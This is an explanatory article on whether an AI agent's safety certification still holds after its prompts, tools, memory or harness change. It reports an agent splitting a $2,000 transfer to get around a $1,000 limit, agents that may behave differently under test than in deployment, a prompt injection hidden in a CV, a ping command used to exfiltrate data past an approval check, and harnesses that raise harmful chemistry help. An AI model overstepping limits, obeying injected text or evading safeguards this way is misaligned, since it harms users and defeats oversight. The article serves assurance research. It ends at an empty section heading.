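# Whether an AI Agent's Safety Certification Still Holds After Its Prompts, Tools, Memory, Data Sources or Peer Agents Change

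## What a safety certification of an AI agent covers

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over several steps. It can search, open files, run programs or send messages, and it uses the results to choose its next action. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Before people rely on an agent, its developer or buyer normally tests it. A certification is someone's decision, based on those tests, that the agent is safe enough for a particular job.

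The tests cover the agent in one configuration, which seldom stays the same. An engineer rewords an instruction, a supplier adds a tool, or the agent saves a note about a customer. Such changes may alter what the agent does even though they don't change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns input into output.

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) calls the layer of prompts and software around an agent's model the harness; other researchers call it a scaffold. A configuration is the exact model version, prompts, tools, permissions, memory, retrieval sources (the collections or search engines that supply documents) and peer agents in use at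 one time.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's computer. If the user asks it to add a diagram to a project's README file, for example, the harness builds a long prompt around that request. The prompt opens with a system message from OpenAI's server, followed by definitions of the tools the agent may call and general instructions for the model in use. Next come a description of what the agent may read and write, any standing instructions from the user's settings and project files, a note of the current folder, and finally the request.

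Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a sampler draws one, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added to the end. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) points out that no checking happens between tokens.

The model outputs either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that prints the README file. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces a message with no tool request. When the user replies, the harness sends the earlier conversation again, including the tool results. If the conversation grows too long for the context window (the largest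 number of tokens the model can handle at once), the harness replaces it with a shorter version, so the method of shortening also affects what the model receives.

Memory, documents and the output of other agents come in by the same route. Anthropic describes agents that write notes to a file and load them again in a later session. Its coding agent loads certain instruction files at the start and looks up others as it works. A lead agent can also hand a task to a sub-agent, which may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. Many parties can therefore change a configuration, including people who have never heard of the certification.

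| Component | What reaches the model | Who or what can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | System message, general and project instructions | Model provider, developer, user |
| Tools | Names, descriptions and parameters; later, results | Developer, user, operator of an outside tool server |
| Permissions | A description of the limits | Developer, user |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions | The agent itself |
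| Retrieval sources | Passages, web pages, file contents | Anyone who can write to the source |
| Peer agents | Messages and summaries | The peer's developer, and everything in the peer's own configuration |

An outside tool server can even revise its list of tools in the middle of a conversation, Bolin notes.

### One stream of tokens

In the software, each of these components has its own file and often its own owner and version number. The model receives a single sequence. Almost all current language models are transformers, which work by attention: the model updates its internal representation of each token with a weighted sum over the other tokens in the context (in models that generate text, over the tokens up to that point). Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split that sum into two parts:

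$$\tilde h_c = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j$$

Here *c* is a position whose value feeds into a decision, such as whether to refuse or which tool to call. *T* is the set of positions holding trusted text, such as the developer's instructions, and *U* is the set holding untrusted text, such as a web page. Each *h* is the representation of one token, α is the weight that attention gives it, and *W* is a matrix of learned numbers. The model multiplies both sums by the same matrix and adds the results, with no label recording which text the numbers came from. If any token in *U* has a weight above zero, the untrusted text enters the calculation behind the decision.

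Developers try to mark the difference between instructions and data. In Codex, every item in the prompt has a role, and system messages are supposed to outweigh developer messages, which outweigh the user's. But the model only learns a tendency to follow that ranking. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". In one example, a candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it for interview, and the system may follow the instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

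A certification may no longer hold even if nobody attacks the agent. A harmless edit to a tool description or a stale note in memory reaches the model through its context, just as the hidden line in the CV does. A team that changes only the calendar tool changes one software component, but this may affect every decision the model makes while that tool's description is in the context.

The word "potentially" matters because most small edits probably change little. Pant and colleagues prove that this kind of architecture cannot perfectly separate trusted from untrusted text, but they do not establish how often this causes failures. For the model's deeper layers, they assume rather than prove that the two kinds of text leave overlapping traces. Their theorem does not cover decisions made outside the model. If an ordinary program blocks every payment above €100, no wording in the stream will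 get a larger payment through. David C recommends such protections for the same reason.

### From test result to certification

Suppose a clinic wants an agent that books appointments and can look up patient records. Four terms that people often confuse refer to different things in this case.

An evaluation systematically assesses a model's or system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or impact. For example, the clinic's testers might send the agent 500 messages that try to extract another patient's record, and find no leaks. Even if the trials are independent, the true leak rate could still be about 0.6%, and the measurement applies only to messages like the ones the testers wrote.

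A safety claim is the statement that the measurement is meant to support. In the clinic example, the claim is "the agent does not disclose one patient's record to another". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. The clinic's claim is about the agent in the configuration that the testers used.

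The safety case is the structured argument that the evidence supports the claim in a stated setting. The argument might be that the zero in 500 is good reason to believe the claim because the testers used the clinic's real record system, the agent's database account can open only the logged-in patient's file, and an outgoing filter catches record numbers. Certification comes last, when the clinic's safety officer reads the safety case and approves the agent only for booking appointments at that clinic.

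After a change to the agent, zero leaks in 500 is still a true record of the test, but it may no longer support the claim. This could happen if, for example, the change gives the agent a database account that can open every file.

An AI agent's safety certification could come from a developer's release board, a hospital, a regulator or a private auditor, so the term does not refer to a single legal regime. All of them face the problem of whether the certification still holds after the agent's configuration changes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes third-party certificates that a change of tools or prompts can invalidate.

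### Four kinds of claim

How much a change matters depends on what the safety claim is about. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a useful way to divide such claims, although it covers the most capable models rather than agents as such. Its safety and security chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, treats a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk. Developers following the code are also expected to assess their safeguards.

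A capability claim sets an upper limit on what the agent can do. For example, "The agent cannot find a stranger's home address" may be true until somebody connects a search engine. A weak test setup makes such a claim look better supported than it is, because it can miss things the agent is able to do. Under the code, developers are to test with tools and scaffolding equivalent to those they expect in use.

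A claim about propensity concerns what an agent tends to do among the things it can do, such as whether it invents facts, treats some patients worse than others, or helps with a harmful request. These tendencies depend heavily on wording and context. In the chemistry tests of Lee, Sriram and Erichson, one model gave harmful help with 2% of direct requests on its own and 20% inside one of the harnesses, although its weights were identical in both cases.

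What the agent is permitted to do is a separate matter, and doesn't follow from how capable the model is. The code lists access to tools and the level of human oversight among a model's affordances, a broad category that also includes the number of users. In an example from Feng and colleagues, one agent has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision, while another has many tools but asks its user before going further.

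An assessment of an agent's permissions should establish what enforces them. Codex tells the model which folders it may write to, and a sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, enforces that limit. The sandbox should still work if someone deletes the instructions. But Bolin explains that it covers only the agent's built-in command tool, and that tools from outside servers have to supply their own protections. So the claim that "the agent cannot write outside this folder" could still be true after a complete rewrite of the instructions but become false when someone adds a file-handling tool.

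The last kind of claim is about how well safeguards work. Developers following the code should consider whether a safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has got around it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. The clinic's outgoing filter, for example, may catch every record number in a chat reply. If the agent is then given an email tool that bypasses the filter, the filter will still work on chat replies, but record numbers could get out by email.

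Evidence for one kind of claim can't replace evidence for another. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves as they work, includes among its conclusions "Capability Evidence Is Not Safety Evidence." If the clinic reruns its booking tests after a change and the agent still books correctly, the clinic learns that the agent is still useful but almost nothing about whether it leaks information.

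### Which earlier results still count

Testers gather evidence for a safety claim about one configuration of an agent. The team then runs a second configuration that has the same model weights but differs in some other way. The evidence transfers if it is still a good reason to believe the claim about the second configuration. Whether it transfers is a separate question from whether the second configuration is safe, because that configuration could be safer than the first and still have no usable evidence behind it.

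The case to consider first is one where the model's weights stay fixed, because it is easy to assume then that nothing important has changed. Suppliers also replace the model, sometimes without telling the agent's owner, and the weights and the surrounding system can then change at the same time.

One answer is to treat the second configuration as a new agent and run the full set of tests again. Lee, Sriram and Erichson come close to this when they advise revisiting safety tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or orchestration logic change. Their caution is reasonable because they do not yet know which parts of a harness caused the differences they measured. But full retests take time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of a major model. Small edits would not all need that long, but if the tool list can change mid-conversation, there is no time for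 a full retest of any length.

Another option is to repeat only the tests whose results the change could affect. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a proposal for carrying evidence about an agent's skills from one setting to another, gives conditions for this. Roughly, old evidence remains admissible if everything it depended on still holds and nothing new undermines it. The paper concedes that this relies mostly on having a complete list of what the evidence depended on. The list is long for an agent that reads its prompts, memory and data as a single stream of tokens, because any part of the stream can affect its behavior. Parts that passed their tests separately may also fail together. *agent-risk* (2026), which deals with risk assessment for changes to agents, shows that when agents share memory, a budget or tools, records of each agent alone are not enough to determine how often they fail jointly. For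 example, if a filter and a human reviewer each miss 1% of leaks, the share that both miss could be anything from zero to 1%.

The remaining option is to check the agent continuously instead of certifying it once. Lee, Zhu and colleagues describe safety cases tied to live measurements, so that a worsening measurement immediately casts doubt on the safety claim. They argue that owners who depend on someone else's model cannot freeze the certified configuration anyway. Live evidence also comes from real use, which is valuable if, as *agent-risk* warns, an agent that can tell a test from deployment may act differently in each. But the changed agent is already in use when the evidence arrives, and a leak that happens once in 100,000 conversations may not be detected until after it has caused harm.

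A team can choose among these approaches for each claim. After adding a tool, the clinic might rerun all its leak tests, keep its old result on database permissions because the account has not changed, and watch live bookings for errors.

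## When old evidence still supports a claim about a changed agent

The clinic could keep its result on database permissions after adding a tool because nothing that result depended on had changed. *SCAFFOLD*, a November 2026 position paper by Nami Cho and Shailja Gupta, turns this kind of reasoning into a rule. They wrote it for skills, the scripts and procedures that an agent stores and reuses, but the same logic applies to a prompt, a tool or a document collection. They ran no experiments and support the rule only with argument and a few constructed examples.

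### The rule and its three verdicts

Suppose the clinic's testers conclude from a test of the database account that the agent cannot open another patient's file. They are relying on several premises. The agent in use must have the same account as the one they tested, the database must still enforce the account's limits, and the agent must have no other route to the files. Cho and Gupta write *R*(*e*, φ) for the set of premises that connect a piece of evidence *e* to a claim φ. When the agent moves from context *c*₁ to context *c*₂, somebody checks each premise *r* and records the answer, Pres(*r*, *c*₁, *c*₂), as true, false or unknown. Leaving out their symbols for background assumptions and company policy, the evidence carries over if and only if

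$$\text{Support}(e,\varphi)\ \text{ and }\ \forall r\in R(e,\varphi):\ \text{Pres}(r,c_1,c_2)=\text{true}$$

For old evidence to still support a claim after an agent changes, it must have supported the claim in the context where testers gathered it, and every premise behind that inference must still hold in the new context.

Transfer is valid if all the premises hold and invalid if at least one has failed. If none has clearly failed but at least one is uncertain, transfer is unresolved, and the evidence doesn't count as support. For example, if the database supplier installs an update overnight and publishes no notes, transfer of the clinic's account test result is unresolved until somebody reruns the test or finds out what the update did. However, a team can't discard a failed test just because the context has changed, since it may still be a reason to doubt the claim.

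Engineers already sort evidence in a similar way for products with many versions. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) gives an example with infusion features where some evidence can be reused for versions without a visual display but needs rechecking for versions with one. A new programmable-infusion feature also adds an alarm that no existing evidence covers. So a change can create a claim that needs new evidence, even if every old result carries over.

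Some claims also need several results together. Goswami (2026), in *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents*, gives the example of a program that should never carry out an invalid action. Supporting that claim takes both a result showing that the program detects invalid actions and a result showing that this detection controls what it carries out. Goswami compared a method that accounts for such combinations with one that treats each result as sufficient. The second method chose inadequate evidence in 135 of 267 test problems, all 135 of them in groups that Goswami had built to include combinations or to have no solution. Likewise, to support the claim that no record numbers get out, the clinic needs both its test of the outgoing filter and evidence that every message passes through the filter.

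### What selective retesting saves

Cho and Gupta's main example is an agent skill that reconciles invoices and has passed twelve checks, three in each of four families. A new version of the tax library then changes how the software rounds amounts, and everything else stays the same.

| Family of checks | Does a premise depend on the old rounding? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and limits on privileges | No | Keep 3 results |
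| Accurate extraction from source documents | No | Keep 3 results |
| Correct tax calculation | Yes | Rerun 3 checks |
| Delivery of the audit log | No | Keep 3 results |

If each check costs *k*, a full retest costs 12*k*. The selective retest costs 3*k* + *h*, where *h* is the cost of working out and checking the dependencies, plus any extra integration test that the selective approach requires. The saving is therefore 9*k* − *h*. At €200 a check, the selective retest saves €1,000 if *h* is €800, but costs €600 more than a full retest if *h* is €2,400. An end-to-end test that the team would run under either plan doesn't change the saving. The team may well need one, because nine valid results about separate parts do not show that the finished invoice is right.

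Most of *h* is probably the cost of people's time. Once somebody has written down the evidence and the rules connecting it to the claims, a computer can often choose the cheapest sufficient set of evidence quickly. Goswami's program typically took under 20 milliseconds with 500 pieces of evidence, though it ran out of time on much smaller problems that had many alternative ways to support each claim. But Goswami supplied the requirements and rules by hand. A team could spread this work over later changes by reusing its map, as long as it keeps the map up to date.

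The example doesn't show that the rule beats existing practice. Software engineers have long used dependency information to choose which tests to repeat, and Cho and Gupta accept that a good existing method given the same map could pick the same three checks. They propose an experiment to compare the methods at equal cost. Their rule would fail the main test if the older methods performed equally well.

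### A premise that nobody listed

The rule can give the wrong result. In one of Cho and Gupta's counterexamples, a team tests its database backup by checking that the file exists and that its checksum, a number computed from the contents to detect corruption, is correct. An upgrade then changes how the database stores its data, and nobody can restore the database from the file. The evidence still counts as valid under the rule because both recorded premises hold, and the team never listed the ability to restore as a premise.

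GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes a similar, real failure. An engineer at the code-hosting company accidentally deleted about 300 GB from the main database, and colleagues then discovered that the daily backups were missing. The backup program came from version 9.2 of the database software while the database ran version 9.6, so the program stopped with an error. It sent warnings by email, but the receiving mail server rejected them, and nobody was responsible for testing the backup procedure. The company lost about six hours of changes to its database, affecting roughly 5,000 projects. A complete list of premises for "we can recover our data" would have included the version of the backup program and, if anyone was relying on the warnings, the settings of the mail system.

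Regular trial restores would probably have exposed the failure even if nobody had thought of either premise. This is a good reason to test the outcome that matters, where possible, instead of something that usually goes with it. A direct test relies on fewer premises that the team could forget.

Better lists help too, but a team still needs grounds for believing that its list is complete. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) note in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* that listing the doubts about a safety argument raises the question of whether the engineers found them all. They want engineers to argue separately that the list is complete, for instance by showing that experienced people used a systematic method, and to report the doubt that remains.

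### Wider permissions and successive changes

Evidence that carries over from one setup to another may not carry over in the opposite direction. In Cho and Gupta's second counterexample, a team tests a reporting skill in a practice environment with read-only access, then runs it with identical text on live data with permission to delete. Evidence about the format of its reports may carry over, but evidence that it leaves records alone does not, because it could not delete anything during the test.

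Removing permissions is usually less worrying than adding them, and a limit that held with broad access will normally hold with narrower access. But evidence about the agent's behavior may not transfer, because an agent that is refused one action may try another. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows mathematically that when blocking an action can change what the agent proposes later, records of the agent without the block may not be enough to predict how the agent and the block will perform together. A team that adds a safeguard may therefore make its agent safer and still need new evidence about how it behaves.

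Successive changes cause a different problem. Cho and Gupta explain that evidence that transfers from the first context to the second, and from the second to the third, does not necessarily transfer from the first to the third if the list of premises was incomplete or an earlier check has gone out of date. For example, the clinic's reviewer might confirm after one change that the database account opens only the logged-in patient's file. Two months later, after an administrator has widened the account's access, a colleague might rely on the reviewer's note.

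The meaning of a premise can also change gradually. Suppose the leak test results apply only while the agent's instructions stay "essentially the same", and reviewers compare each new version with the one before. Twenty edits could each pass, yet the final version could have little in common with the instructions the testers used. Similarly, if the clinic accepts any change that raises the leak rate by no more than 0.1 percentage points, ten accepted changes could raise it by a full point.

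Comparing each change with the original configuration solves the problem of drift but may miss combinations of changes. Suppose the clinic has a restricted database account and an outgoing filter, and either one would stop a certain leak. One engineer removes the filter because the account is restricted, and another widens the account's access because the safety case still lists the filter. Each engineer's reasoning is correct for the configuration described in the safety case, but together their changes leave nothing to stop the leak. To avoid this, the clinic needs a record of every change since the tests, and somebody has to check the full list of premises against the current configuration.

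### Can anyone list what a language model's behavior depends on?

I think this is the most serious objection to the rule.

The tax checks in the invoice example depend on a rounding rule that someone can look up, but a language model's tendency to refuse a request or keep a secret may depend on anything in its context. Lee and colleagues have not yet traced their chemistry results to particular parts of a harness. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites several studies in which changes in wording that kept the meaning the same led to very different responses, even in larger models and after further training.

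Some of the premises aren't in the context. Companies that run language models usually process several users' requests in one batch. The batch size can slightly alter the arithmetic and occasionally the model's answer. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, sent three small models the same prompts under different batch conditions. Automatic scoring flagged 0.51% of the safety results as changed. After reading 63 candidate cases, Kadadekar judged 17 to be real changes in behavior, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. In a larger comparison of 15 models, more of the changes went from compliance to refusal than the other way.

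The clinic's 500-message test would be too imprecise to detect an effect this small. The effect can also be removed with software designed to give the same result at any batch size. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspect cases, 22 changed with the standard software and none with this version. But someone had to suspect batch size first, and there is no way to know how many other such premises remain, or whether they are all as harmless.

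### Claims enforced outside the model

The best reply to the objection is that many important claims don't depend on the model's behavior. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program that might be hostile. Ordinary software outside the model approves or rejects each action. The security argument has three main premises: the policy forbids the right things, the software enforces it correctly, and every relevant action passes through that software before taking effect. None of these premises is about the prompt or the model's weights, so the evidence would still apply after an engineer rewrote the prompt or replaced the model, as long as all three remained true.

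The difference is easiest to see by applying two changes to the clinic's agent.

| Claim | New instructions | New email tool |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot open another patient's file | Valid, if the account and the routes to the files are unchanged | Unresolved until someone checks whether the tool can reach files |
| No record number leaves the clinic | Unresolved, because the agent may now write numbers in a form the filter misses | Invalid, if email bypasses the filter |
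| The agent does not pressure patients into booking | Unresolved | Unresolved |

Ray shows that an outside gate can fully enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite point and the gate can recognize that point from its records. A daily cap on payments to each recipient qualifies, as does a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" does not, because the gate must allow or block the payment before its records can show whether a confirmation follows. A ban on emailing personal information to strangers is hard to enforce for a different reason: it needs a judge, often another model, to decide whether a text contains personal information, and that judge makes mistakes. The claim then depends on the judge's behavior, which brings its own long list of premises.

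Even a short list of permitted commands can contain a mistake. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not before running the network command "ping". An attacker could use ping to smuggle out secrets inside the address lookup it triggers. Still, an engineer can check the permitted commands one by one, which nobody can do with the influences on a model's choice of words.

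The claim a control enforces may also be narrower than the one people care about. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) points out that simple connection controls can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved address but not from sending too much information to an approved one. In an experiment in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026), a simulated bank prohibited transfers above $1,000 and the splitting of larger sums to get around the limit. In one version, where the software recorded violations without stopping them, an agent asked to move $2,000 made two transfers of $1,000. A control that checked only the size of each transfer would have allowed both.

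The same experiment shows why evidence for an enforced claim can't support a claim about behavior. When the software blocked prohibited transfers, Llama 3.1, an older open model, still attempted them in 82% of the scenarios that required some arithmetic first. The claim that no prohibited transfer goes through could therefore be true even though the agent plainly did not respect the limit. A team that recorded only completed transfers might see no violations, decide that the agent was trustworthy, and remove the block that had prevented them.

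### Partial credit for evidence about behavior

A team will often have to mark a claim about behavior "unresolved" and run new tests. Each property needs its own test, even when nothing inside the system has changed. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) reports on an automated tool that diagnoses failures in groups of agents. In its original setting, the tool returned the same verdict in all 287 cases after the researchers removed irrelevant records. In a workflow that other people had developed, the unchanged tool did so in only 13 of 28 cases. Another property did carry over fully, as the tool returned "unknown" in all 28 cases when the researchers deleted the decisive evidence. The tasks also differed between the two settings, so the figures don't show how much of the gap the new workflow caused.

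Old results may still be useful when the verdict is unresolved. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, study when scientists can apply an experimental finding to a new population. Their method uses a diagram of what the populations share and how they differ, and can identify which further observations would justify the transfer. A team that can accurately describe what changed in its agent might likewise need a few targeted measurements instead of a full retest, but it would have to understand the causes of the agent's behavior better than most teams now do.

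Another approach gives old evidence less weight. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers how an old system's record can inform the assessment of a replacement that people believe to be better. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, partly because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. On these assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for about as much as 120 in summer. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence about summer, because it cannot remove the assessor's doubt about whether summer is as safe.

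That calculation covers a change in the car's surroundings, and the researchers leave changes to the car's own software for future work. Applying it to an agent would require a defensible probability that the new configuration is no worse than the old one. In the chemistry tests, harmful help jumped within a single harness, which is a reason not to assume a high probability. A team would need to test the new configuration to justify one, so the old evidence would save less testing.

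## Changes to prompts and orchestration code

An agent's orchestration code is the part of its harness that determines how often the model is called and what text goes into each call. Three studies from 2026 measured how differences in this code or in the instructions affect safety results, and the results of two appear at first to conflict. In one, two of three harnesses barely changed the average safety score. In the other, a harness raised the share of harmful requests that got harmful help from 2% to 72%.

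### What each call to the model receives

The simplest harness sends the user's whole request to the model once and returns the answer. Many agents make several calls. The ReAct pattern is the ordinary agent loop with a written thought before each tool call. A critic pattern adds a call in which the model reviews the first answer under different instructions before a final revision. Map-reduce splits the request into smaller questions, answers each in a separate call (a worker), and combines the workers' answers in a final call.

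Splitting a request into parts can remove the fact that makes it unsafe. Suppose a patient asks the clinic's agent for the next free slot and for the reason for her sister's appointment in May. A model given the whole message can detect that the patient is asking about someone else. If a map-reduce harness sends a worker only "What was the appointment in May for?", the worker lacks the information that would give it grounds to refuse. The last call includes the original message, but by then the worker's answer is also in its context.

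The code also determines which instructions go with each call. In the harnesses built for a large comparison in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the system message held the test instructions, but the calls that split a question or criticized an answer replaced them with their own instructions. A safety rule in such an agent's system message would be missing from those calls. Instructions in the system message can also interfere with the harness. In a small trial of another harness, restrictive instructions in the system message kept GPT-5.2 from using the harness's own functions in all ten cases.

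### Three harnesses and a lost list of answers

Gringras compared direct calls to six models with calls through ReAct, critic and map-reduce harnesses. The study used the February 2026 versions of the models, and newer versions have since replaced most of them. The questions came from four benchmarks: 800 on social bias, 817 on common misconceptions, 500 on whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, and 500 on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. After exclusions, there were 60,112 scored answers.

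With direct calls, 75.9% of the answers counted as safe. ReAct scored 75.1% and the critic harness 75.0%, both within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance. Map-reduce scored 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 answers.

Most of the questions were multiple choice, but the map-reduce harness usually dropped the answer options before the workers were called. When Gringras recorded the text of individual calls, the options appeared in 75 of the 150 requests that entered the harness but in only 8 of the 423 calls to workers, because the model that split the question had left them out. The workers wrote free-form answers to parts of the problem, and the last call, which did see the options, had to use those answers to pick one.

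To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt for 200 of the bias and misconception questions. That recovered most of the loss for three models, 40% of it for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4.

| Model | Safe answers, direct calls | Change under map-reduce, all benchmarks (points) | Change on sycophancy questions (points) | Loss recovered with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
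| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 | −16.8 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 | −4.2 | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 | +3.3 | 40% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 | +1.2 | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +0.9 | +18.8 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | +0.8 | no data | not tested |

The last column covers only the 200 questions on which Llama 4 had lost 7.5 points. Its estimates are rough, and the true figure for GPT-5.2 could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 67%. A small trial with LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, had a similar result. LangChain's version of map-reduce also gives workers the original question, and DeepSeek's score on 50 bias questions fell by 4 points with it, compared with 28 points with Gringras's version. Two harnesses called "map-reduce" can therefore differ a lot, and a safety case that records only that name omits an important detail, which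 is whether workers see the original question.

Average resistance to sycophancy differed by only 0.4 points between direct answers and map-reduce across the five models with usable data, but two of the models changed much more, in opposite directions. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 49.0% of direct answers and 32.2% under map-reduce, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8% on the same questions.

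One possible reason is that the model writes the sub-questions, so the same code produces different text with different models. About half of Opus's sets of sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, and Opus resisted the user in 19% of those cases and 46% of the others. Llama 4 repeated such details only a quarter of the time. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and the association doesn't show that the repeated details caused the sycophancy.

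The reassuring ReAct result provides little evidence about agents that make hundreds of tool calls. The harness had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a search over the prompt, and it called the model again only after a tool call. In about three quarters of the ReAct answers, the model used no tool, so it ran once, much as in a direct call but with extra instructions. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without Opus in the data, the map-reduce loss shrinks to 5.6 points.

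### When the measurement changes along with the agent

If a harness turns a multiple-choice question into an open one, part of any change in the score may come from the change in format. To see how large this part could be, Gringras put 220 questions to five models in both formats. Every call included the full question.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
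| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Changing only the question format moved the safety scores by roughly 5 to 20 points and changed the ranking of the models. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best on multiple-choice questions, with 57%, while Opus did best on open ones, with 75%. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so the gap between formats reflects differences in both behavior and marking.

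Map-reduce probably scored badly because its workers answered without seeing the options, and a last call then had to choose among them. The difficulty of open questions is a less likely cause, since the models did better with open questions on bias and misconceptions. The loss is real for anyone who runs multiple-choice tasks through such a harness. But patients don't send the clinic multiple-choice questions, so the 7.3 points don't estimate how many more unsafe answers they would get.

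The scoring method can also make an agent's safety appear to change. An agent's answers tend to be longer and contain more reasoning than a bare model's, which can cause errors in a program that detects refusals by looking for certain phrases. Gringras found that such a program would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. One apparent drop of 28.6 points disappeared when a language model did the judging. A team comparing test results from before and after an edit should therefore score both sets of answers the same way and check that the method works on both.

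### Harmful chemistry requests in five science harnesses

The chemistry study by Lee and colleagues avoids the problem of lost answer options because its requests were open-ended. They sent 50 requests for harmful chemistry help to four GPT models, first directly and then through five harnesses that other researchers had built for chemistry and biomedical work. Each model received each request three times, and they counted an attack as successful if at least one answer gave harmful help. In a separate test, an automated attacker adapted its requests to the model's earlier replies.

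| Set-up | GPT-5.2, direct request | GPT-5.5, direct request | GPT-6-Luna, direct request | GPT-5.2, adaptive attack | GPT-5.5, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 4% | 4% | 56% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 2% | 36% | 60% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 4% | 76% | 60% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 4% | 76% | 56% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 2% | 62% | 54% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 4% | 58% | 38% |

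With GPT-5.2, ordinary requests with no trick in them got harmful help 2% of the time from the model alone and 20%, 24% or 72% of the time in three of the harnesses. GPT-5.5 on its own resisted the adaptive attack almost completely, but in the harnesses the attack succeeded on 38% to 60% of requests. A certifier who had relied on the 2% figure would have badly misjudged all five agents.

Some harnesses left safety unchanged or improved it. STELLA left the results for direct requests unchanged or slightly better with all four models, and CACTUS cut the success rate of the adaptive attack on GPT-5.2 from 56% to 36%. Across all 80 comparisons by Lee and colleagues, which included two other styles of adversarial prompt, harmful help rose in 54, stayed the same in 11 and fell in 15. Many of the small changes may be due to chance, since a single request changes the result by 2 percentage points.

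Judged by harmful help alone, GPT-6-Luna looks like the best case for carrying old evidence over, because its rate stayed between 2% and 4% in every set-up. But the model explicitly refused 46% of direct requests on its own and only 9% inside DrugAgent, and a team that tracked only harmful help would have missed this drop. Harmful help may have stayed rare because many of the answers were incomplete or chemically wrong, and that protection could disappear with a more capable model.

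These effects are partly so large because a request counted as successful if any of three attempts succeeded. When the three attempts are averaged, DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's rate from 1.3% to 50.0%, an increase of 49 points instead of 70. In one comparison involving STELLA, harmful help rose by 4 points on one measure and fell by 4 on the other. The any-of-three measure is better for assessing the threat from someone who can keep trying, while the average is better for estimating how often ordinary use goes wrong. GPT-5.5 was used for all three judges, and no chemists checked whether the harmful answers would work.

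Lee and colleagues switched off parts of two harnesses but did not find the cause. With GPT-5.5, the adaptive attack succeeded on 54% of requests in the full STELLA harness, 52% without its external tools and 56% without its memory. In Biomni, removing the tools raised the success rate from 56% to 60%. These results make it less likely that tools or memory alone caused the rise. The instructions, the added context and the repeated calls remain possible causes. However, the parts of a harness depend on each other, so removing one can disturb the rest. Changes in scientific skill don't explain the results either. With GPT-5.2, STELLA raised accuracy on difficult science questions from 62% to 76% without giving more harmful help on direct requests, while DrugAgent lowered accuracy to 28%.

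### Refusing more without judging better

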